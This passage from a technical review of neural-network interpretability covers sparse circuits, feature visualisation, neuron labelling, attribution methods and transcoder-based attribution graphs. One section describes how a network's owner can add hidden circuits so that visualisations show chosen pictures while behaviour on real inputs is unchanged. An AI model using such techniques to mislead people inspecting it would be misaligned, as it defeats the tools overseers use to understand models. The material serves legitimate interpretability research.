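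Multiplying the weights through this circuit would have hidden how it works, since the threshold is nonlinear. Sparsity leaves few enough connections to follow one step at a time, with the nonlinear operations in place. This helps less as tasks become harder. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the simplified description leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. Each of the three circuits they examined by hand took a researcher about a day.

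Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are designed for large, regular blocks of numbers. Making a model sparser without enlarging it makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable language models.

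One way to try to explain an existing dense model is to train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" before each attention or MLP layer that translate activations between the two models in both directions. In one test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from four-layer models.

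Turner and colleagues report that when Drori repeated the weight-sparse experiments, some circuits were small and easy to interpret but did not match what the model was computing. Drori therefore warns against judging the method only by how small a circuit can be at a given loss.

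## Finding out what a neuron responds to

Researchers can interpret a diagram of weights, such as the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found, only once they know what its neurons respond to. To find out, they usually either collect the dataset examples that activate a neuron most strongly or synthesise an input that does so, a technique called feature visualisation.

To find the top examples, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of images or texts, records the neuron's activation on each and keeps those with the highest activations, often nine. Real examples are easy to recognise, but each contains many things. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't reveal whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch. A synthesised image needs to contain only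 what raises the activation, so in principle it could show which one the neuron responds to.

### Searching for the strongest input

The usual search is activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues posed as an optimisation problem. Let a(x) be the sum entering the chosen neuron, including its bias, when the input is x. With the network's weights fixed, the search looks for

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

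where argmax means the input with the largest value of a, and ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm of the input. Without a limit on the norm, the search could often raise the activation simply by making the image more intense. Each gradient ascent step is

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the images in the dataset, rescaled the image to it after every step, and stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

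For the output y of network A, the gradient at (3, 1) is (1, −1), so a step of 0.5 gives (3.5, 0.5). Rescaling this to the original norm of 3.16 gives (3.13, 0.45), which raises y from 2 to 2.68. Repeating the step and the rescaling moves the input toward (2.24, −2.24), where y is 4.47.

The same search for the hidden neuron h2 ends at (−2.24, 2.24) in both network A and network B, even though h2 is active at (3, 1) only in network B. Like composed weights, the input it finds does not show the effect of the bias.

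In networks trained on photographs, following the gradient alone usually produces something like static, which activates the neuron strongly but which nobody can recognise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, explain that the gradient often has large components at high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel, whereas natural images consist mostly of slower changes. Most methods therefore add a regulariser R(x), a penalty for images that look unnatural, and maximise a(x) − λ·R(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The step becomes

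x ← x + η · (∂a/∂x − λ · ∂R/∂x)

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Other methods blur or shift the image slightly at every step, or restrict the search to images that a trained image generator can produce. Zhu and Cangelosi adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels.

Regularisers can change which image the search selects. Suppose a noisy image gives a neuron an activation of 10 and a penalty of 6, while a smooth image gives 8 and 1. Without the penalty, the search selects the noisy image. With λ = 1, subtracting the penalties leaves scores of 4 and 7, so it selects the smooth one. The published picture then shows a recognisable input that the neuron responds to strongly, but not the one it responds to most.

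### One picture or several

Gradient ascent can end at different images depending on where it starts. Erhan and colleagues tested this by running the search from nine random starts for each neuron, in small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or on natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations, even in the third hidden layer. This surprised them, because the activation of such a neuron is a highly nonlinear function of the image. They also tested each neuron's pattern on the other neurons in the layer and found that most patterns were fairly specific to their own neuron.

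Agreement between random starts doesn't prove that a neuron responds to only one type of input. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that different starts often converge on similar images even for neurons that respond to several distinct types, which they call facets. An "apple" neuron in an image classifier, for instance, has to respond to both red and green apples.

Network A is a small example with two facets. Its output is as large at (−2.24, 2.24) as at (2.24, −2.24), and a search finds whichever point is on the side of the line x1 = x2 where it started. Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the images if different starts gave different results, but here the average is (0, 0), where the output is zero. Facets can also mix within a single image, when one corner develops towards a green pepper and another towards a red one.

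Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, therefore made several pictures per neuron. They took the training photographs of a class, sorted them into ten groups by their activations in a late layer, and averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group. They then started a separate search from each average. For the "grocery store" neuron, the results included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. For each hidden neuron, they used the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that activated it most strongly. They found several facets at every level of the network, with more in the higher layers. Because each search started from real photographs, some of the variety may come from the starting images instead of the neuron.

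### What people can predict from the pictures

A picture that correctly describes a neuron should let people predict how the neuron responds to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either photographs or images synthesised with a popular method from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017).

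In the first experiment, with 10 participants, accuracy was 82% with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Without any references, it was close to the chance level of 50%. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants and images presented in the same way, accuracy was 72% with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw a single strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65% with synthesised images and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels with particularly clear visualisations made little difference.

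Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. Their result is therefore evidence against using synthesised images for that purpose, but it doesn't test whether they separate what causes a neuron to respond from what usually appears with it.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

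The study tested 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Crowdworkers were right about 67% of the time with synthesised images and between 66% and 67% of the time with photographs or other kinds of reference. Without references they were right 60% of the time, which is above chance, perhaps because a patch over the main object is a good guess. Synthesised images helped a little, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that they conveyed causes better than photographs did.

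Newer visualisation methods have had some success in tests with people. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) repeated the patch test, comparing its own method, MACO, with an older method and a control group that saw no visualisations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the type of visualisation significantly affected whether the 174 participants answered correctly. But the tested neurons were class outputs, whose meanings are known in advance, and no group saw photographs as references. *VITAL* (2025) reports that its images were more understandable than those of other methods in a study with 58 participants, though images can be easier to name without helping people better predict what a neuron does.

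Neurons in larger networks do not seem easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared image models using a task like Borowski and colleagues' and found no benefit from a bigger model or dataset, or from a different architecture or training method. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, have since found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because the weakly activating references let them rule out one of the answers.

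This reverses the order of the two models. ResNet-50 had the higher original accuracy, 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own control and ResNet-50 only 23. This doesn't explain the advantage of photographs in Borowski and colleagues' study, which also appeared when participants saw no weakly activating images.

In their own study, Colin and colleagues asked participants to click where a unit would be active in a new photograph, instead of choosing between two images. The units came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations using a small number of active units. On a scale where 50 is chance, participants scored 86 for units from an ordinary image classifier and 71 for units from DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Yet when participants described units in words, they were most confident about those from DINOv2.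 People's confidence that they understand a unit is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict its activity.

### Pictures that don't match normal behaviour

A network's owner can make its visualisations show almost anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this by exploiting the fact that a search starting from noise never passes through an image that looks like a photograph. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from the search. Let F be a neuron that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. Their circuit amounts to

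B = ReLU(D − k·E)
C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))
A = ReLU(B + C)

where k is a large constant. With k = 100, D = 5 and F = 3, a photograph gives B = 0 and C = 3, so the new neuron A copies the feather neuron. During the search, B = 5 and C = 0, so A copies the doughnut neuron, and the search produces a doughnut.

Such circuits, added to every output of InceptionV1, can swap the visualisations of a whole layer or replace them with a chosen picture such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay inactive on photographs but respond to the much stronger activations that synthesised images usually cause. In ResNet-50, this made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the accuracy.

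A network can process visualisations differently from photographs even when nobody has tampered with it. Geirhos and colleagues synthesised images for the class outputs of an ordinary InceptionV1 and compared the activations these images caused in each layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between a class's visualisation and its photographs was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

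Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs. The experiment supports this for one visualisation method applied to class outputs, where the correct class is known, but it didn't test pictures of hidden neurons. Differences in the earliest layers are less worrying, since a synthesised cat may have unusual textures and still show the right shapes. They accept this for low-level features, but expected more similarity in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

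Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose a user knows which inputs give a neuron its lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. For a new input, the user can guess the midpoint of the two activations and be wrong by at most half the range. They showed that no better guarantee is possible for neural networks in general, or even for functions that only increase. For example, if a neuron with one input has activation 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, its activation may jump just after x = 0 or just before x = 1, so at x = 0.5 it could be close to 1 or 0.

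The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is consistent with people predicting neurons' responses better than chance from visualisations of trained networks. But a user can't tell from the visualisation alone whether it is a reliable guide to a particular neuron. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them, and caution that top examples can also be manipulated.

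### Below the strongest activations

Top examples have a similar weakness, because they come only from the upper end of a neuron's range. Suppose a neuron in a language model is active on 10,000 tokens. Its activation is 10 on 100 tokens in legal texts and 2 on the other 9,900, which are in recipes and sports reports. The top 20 examples all come from legal texts, although the recipes and sports reports account for 95% of the neuron's total activation.

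Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured this effect in the language model Gemma 3 4B. They used a sort test, in which a unit counts as having a single meaning to the extent that its examples can be told apart from those of other units. They compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, the trained substitute for an MLP layer. They treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units because neurons in this model can have negative activations.

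When the examples came only from the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the examples came from the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent groups. A label based on top examples can therefore be wrong most of the times a neuron is active, even if it correctly describes the strongest responses. How much this matters depends on the effect of the weaker activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's other experiments suggest that the strongest ones have most of the effect on the model.

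### Automatic descriptions

Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so researchers increasingly have language models write the labels. In the method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, one language model, the explainer, reads the examples that most activate a neuron and writes a short description. Another, the simulator, uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description's score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

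A description's predictions can correlate highly with a neuron's activations even if they miss the weak ones. If a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 10, 2, 2 and 2, a description that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0 misses three of the four active tokens but still has a correlation of 0.96. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter test. A language model receives a description and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the unit's activation range, and has to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing gets the whole order right one time in six.

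The examples may also leave out what the neuron responds to. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed gradient times input for the activations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, to find which earlier tokens caused them. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the effect only in the first three layers. In later layers, a short excerpt around the token where the neuron activates most strongly can omit the cause, so ADAG gives its explainer these attribution scores as well as the text.

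Arora and colleagues compared labels written by language models with labels written by people for eight groups of neurons involved in naming the capitals of US states. For descriptions of the inputs that activate a group, the average correlation was 0.77 for the language models and 0.78 for people. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, it was 0.81 for the language models and 0.65 for people. The comparison may favour the language models, because the system generates several candidate labels and keeps the best-scoring one, and the simulator that scores them is itself a language model.

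Scores also depend on which neurons and examples the researchers choose. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) reports an average score of 0.83 for 430 neurons in image networks, all selected because their top 20 images resembled one another. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model chooses the better of two descriptions of a text that activates a neuron. The model's instructions let a description win if any one of its themes fits, which favors descriptions that list many themes. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of structural shortcuts in the data behind such scores. A simple control is to score each neuron with another neuron's description. If the score hardly drops, it can't be due to the original description.

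Neurons look less interpretable when they are chosen at random. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work from 2024 on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 randomly chosen neurons with 100 features from a sparse autoencoder. A language model described what each neuron or feature responds to, then used the descriptions to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. When the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

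## Tracing one answer through the layers

A description of a neuron covers many inputs, so it doesn't show whether the neuron contributed to a particular answer. To find the neurons behind one answer, researchers apply attribution to a network's hidden units instead of its inputs, then trace how each unit affected later ones. Like a saliency map, the result applies to a single input, but it also covers the layers between input and output.

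### Scoring hidden units

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended integrated gradients (IG) to hidden neurons in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). At each point on IG's line from the baseline x′ to the input x, the chain rule splits the derivative for an input into one term for each neuron in a chosen layer. The score of neuron h_j, called its conductance, keeps only the terms that pass through h_j:

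Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · average along the line of (∂y/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x_i)

At (3, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), networks A and B have these terms:

| Route | A: x1 | A: x2 | A: total | B: x1 | B: x2 | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Through h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Both (IG) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

An IG map contains only the bottom row, which is the same for both networks. The hidden neurons contribute (2, 0) in network A and (4, −2) in network B, but an input map cannot show this difference.

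Scores for hidden neurons also depend on a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change a score's sign. In network B, h2 falls from 10 at (0, 0) to 8 at (3, 1), which lowers the output by 2, so its score against the (0, 0) baseline is −2. Against a baseline of zero activation, its score is 8, which matches the earlier ablation. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only −2 might wrongly expect the output to rise if h2 were switched off.

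Researchers often compare a unit with its activation on a second input that differs in one respect, such as a singular subject instead of a plural one. In activation patching, they copy the unit's activation from the second input into the run on the first and measure how the output changes. This takes one run per unit, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates the change for every unit from a single backward pass:

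change in output ≈ (activation on second input − activation on first) · ∂y/∂h_j

In network B, with (0, 0) as the second input, the estimate for h2 is (10 − 8) · 1 = 2, which is exact because the output is linear in h2. Like the input gradient, attribution patching fails when later layers saturate, because the derivative is then zero. It gives an estimate of zero even if removing the unit would lower the output.

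IG on activations addresses this by averaging the derivative along the line between the two activations. But each step needs its own backward pass, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that IG is noisy in deep models.

They therefore use RelP (relevance patching), which needs one backward pass. RelP multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient, but computes the gradient as if the nonlinear steps were linear. To do this, it fixes the attention patterns, the divisor in layer normalisation and the nonlinear factor in each neuron at their forward-pass values. Where the network multiplies two signals, RelP also halves the gradient for each.

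These changes matter in Llama models, where each MLP neuron computes g · σ(g) · u. Here g and u are two weighted sums of the layer's input, and σ is the sigmoid function. If g = 2 and u = 3, then σ(g) is about 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. Ordinary gradient times input attributes 6.54 to g and 5.28 to u, which together are more than twice the activation. With σ(g) frozen and both gradients halved, g and u receive 2.64 each, which add up to the activation, as the sum property requires.

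RelP changes only the backward pass, so the network's output stays the same. Even a good RelP score is only a prediction of what an intervention would do. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use RelP to find candidate neurons and then intervene on them to check those predictions.

### Building an attribution graph

A list of scored neurons shows which ones mattered, but not how they affected each other. An attribution graph adds these connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one for a single prompt and a chosen next token.

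They begin by training a transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from their inputs. Its features far outnumber the layers' neurons, but only a few are active for any token. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_k is the residual stream at layer k, the feature activations a_k and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_l are

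a_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k · x_k)
ŷ_l = Σ W_dec,k→l · a_k, summed over all layers k up to l

where JumpReLU passes on values above a learned threshold and replaces the rest with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

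Errors build up if the transcoder simply replaces every MLP layer. In the 18-layer model, the modified network chose the same next token as the original on only half of a test set. The test was fairly hard because it contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a constant at each layer and token position to supply whatever the transcoder misses. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The modified model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The constants guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the transcoder found the right mechanism.

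The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and error nodes for the added constants. An error node can affect other nodes, but it has no inputs or interpretation of its own. The edge from feature s to node t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the feature's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from s to t, including those through the frozen attention heads. Because the features' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left, the edges into a feature add up to the value it receives before the threshold.

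In an invented example, a "Texas" feature receives 3 from the embedding of "Dallas" and 1 from an error node, so its activation is 4. If its weight to the output "Austin" is 1.5, the edge between them is 4 · 1.5 = 6. A feature with zero activation has no outgoing effect, however large its virtual weights, so a graph for one prompt leaves out much of the interference that clutters a diagram of weights.

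Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node, so the shares entering each node add up to 1. To calculate one node's influence on another, they multiply the shares along each path between them and add up the results. They keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

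The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes. People label the features and group similar ones into supernodes. They do the grouping by hand because no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried covered all the groupings they needed.

### Adding 36 and 59

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of final digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other features respond to the approximate size of the numbers and promote sums near 92. Together, the two routes favour 95. An input map could show that the digits matter, but it wouldn't separate the route for the last digit from the one for the approximate total.

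Ameisen and colleagues tested this by giving features the opposite of their original activation. When they did this to the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit and using the last digit of 9 + 9. When they did the same to the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 we might expect from 6 + 6. These results are consistent with the broad division into two routes, but we can't predict every digit from the intervention.

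Intermediate features such as "6 and 9" have a mathematical reason to exist. A feature that adds up evidence from each number separately and then applies a threshold can't detect all sums of 5 in one step without also responding to a wrong sum. If it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums have the same total evidence.

Addition also makes labels unusually easy to check, because there are only 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers had concluded from ordinary text examples that the "6 and 9" feature detects sums ending in 5, and they found the mistake when they ran the addition problems. Similar errors are harder to detect for most features, because nobody can list all the texts those features respond to.

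### How much of the answer a graph explains

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's embeddings along paths without error nodes. The completeness score, which is less strict, averages the fraction of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighting each node by its influence on the output.

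If "Austin" in the invented Dallas example also receives 2 directly from the embedding and −2 from a second error node, its input shares are 0.6 from the "Texas" feature, 0.2 from the embedding and 0.2 from the error node. The "Texas" feature gets 0.75 of its input from the embedding. The replacement score is 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.65. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.6, which gives (1 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.75)/1.6, or about 0.78.

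This completeness score rises towards 1 as the graph improves. It is different from the sum property of IG, which some papers also call completeness, and from circuit completeness, where a perfect value is 0.

Long paths lower the replacement score most. If every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. This helps explain why Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

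Recent averages are similar or somewhat higher. On 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, Zhuo and colleagues report 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. Their method fixes the total number of active features per token, and training determines how many go to each layer. The three other designs they tested scored between 0.577 and 0.589 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The two studies used different prompts and transcoders, so the gap doesn't establish how the scores change with model size.

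Even in Zhuo and colleagues' best graphs, about 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Pruning a graph removes more of the calculation. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A graph of a few dozen nodes may therefore omit a large part of the calculation, and the diagrams in papers are often simpler still.

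The choice of prompts probably makes the method look better than it is. Zhuo and colleagues, following Ameisen and colleagues, included a prompt only if the model predicted its next token correctly and that token hadn't already appeared in the text. This avoids trivial cases but excludes copying from earlier in the prompt, where the prediction often depends heavily on attention patterns that the graph takes as given.

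A high replacement score also doesn't guarantee that a graph is readable or correct. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph with all of a model's neurons as nodes scores 1.0 because nothing is missing. Using more active features can also raise the score. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, probably because it used 452 active features per token, while the others used 360 or fewer.

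To check the graph's connections, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and the modified one. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation pointed in similar directions in both models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. This agreement weakened considerably over further layers, so short connections in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

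Some of the successful interventions are weak evidence for the graph. With attention fixed, a test of a direct edge is almost certain to succeed, because the intervention repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. Only the effects further along the chain really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set features to negative multiples of their activation to change the model's answer, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

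### What a graph leaves out

Frozen attention is the most serious limit because it makes some graphs useless. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The graph shows features for "Sally" leading to the output "Sally", but not why the head attended to that part of the text. Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a feature for the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

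Error nodes can hide a mechanism altogether. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal features came from. The transcoder's training data contained little text of this kind, so the method may work worst on the unusual prompts that safety investigators most want to understand.

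A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for questions the model can't answer. To see this, a researcher has to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and include the features active in either.

Features may be too specific for the question at hand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each feature covered only some contexts for the word, and larger transcoders had more specific features. The circuits for two prompts can therefore look different even if a person would describe both in the same words.

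Cross-layer transcoders can also make a many-step mechanism look shorter than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in the first layer. If the later steps only amplify the same signal, the shorter graph loses nothing important. But the longer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, an interaction absent from the shorter one. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits part of its mechanism.

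### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can avoid a transcoder's reconstruction errors by tracing the model's own neurons. Many had dismissed this option because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used an MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream instead of its neuron activations. The layer applies its nonlinear function separately to each neuron but not to its outputs, so individual neurons may be more likely to develop their own roles during training.

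They tested this with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to choose, for example, between "is" and "are" after "The parents", or between "does" and "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence types, they computed attributions on 300 pairs of sentences whose subjects differed in number, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and evaluated it on 40 new pairs. They measured the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. Ablating everything outside a perfect circuit would preserve all of this difference, and ablating the circuit itself would remove all of it.

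With ten-step IG, circuits of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the MLP layers' output numbers, but still larger than circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder. With RelP instead of IG, the neuron circuits were about as small as the sparse autoencoder circuits. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, in a model with 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. RelP also needed less computation, with one backward pass instead of ten. It still did better than IG when the researchers computed the attributions by comparing activations with zero instead of with activations from the second sentence of each pair.

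A circuit also includes the connections, or edges, between neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the edges between them. Around 100,000 edges preserved over 80% of the logit difference. The ranking worked best when it counted only the direct effect of one neuron on another, excluding effects that pass through other neurons. A circuit of 200 neurons is small compared with the whole model, but a graph with 100,000 edges is far too large for a person to read.

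The agreement results concern template sentences and a choice between two verb forms, which is among the simplest language tasks. Yao and colleagues found an even smaller circuit for the same task in Pythia-1b, where a single attention head and 18 neurons carried most of the signal. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia. Their tests did not require near-perfect scores, so the two neuron counts aren't directly comparable.

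They also followed the circuit through training. Pythia-1b was correct on 99.0% of sentence pairs after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps and on 94.8% at the end, but the mechanism changed a good deal in between. Two attention heads controlled agreement early on, a third took over later, and the number of neurons needed fell. Like networks A and B, two versions of a model can behave much alike while working differently inside, and here training produced the difference by itself.

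Similar methods exist for image classifiers. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi start with one image and find several circuits, each for a visual concept in that image. They connect two neurons if the later one depends on the earlier one and both respond to related content. Requiring related content makes the circuits easier to name, but it may leave out neurons that matter because they suppress an unrelated alternative.

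### From Dallas to Austin

A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas can first work out that the state is Texas and then recall Austin. Lindsey and colleagues studied such questions in 2025 using cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions.

They attributed the sum of the five largest logits and kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of it. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Each already had an automatically written description, and the researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

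The researchers tested each group of neurons by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4, a procedure called steering. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states, as expected if these neurons identify the state. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For most of the 50 questions in the dataset, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the name of the state.

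This is good evidence for a separate step that turns a state into its capital, but the evidence for the complete diagram is weaker. The researchers selected fewer than a tenth of the traced neurons by hand, chose a different steering factor for each group, and excluded 12 neurons from their circuits. The experiments don't show how much of the answer the 23 neurons together explain. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they think the next step is to improve automatic grouping and description.

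### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add if neurons can already form good circuits. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of individual neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7.

In 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features are usually a minority of the features, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they account for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They are much rarer in early layers. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders.

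A feature that reflects something real in the model should appear again when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random start. With about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in the second transcoder, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million features, 32 times as many, only 22,000 had a match, roughly double the earlier number. That is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer when positive and negative sides count separately, but just under half of the matches were neuron features.

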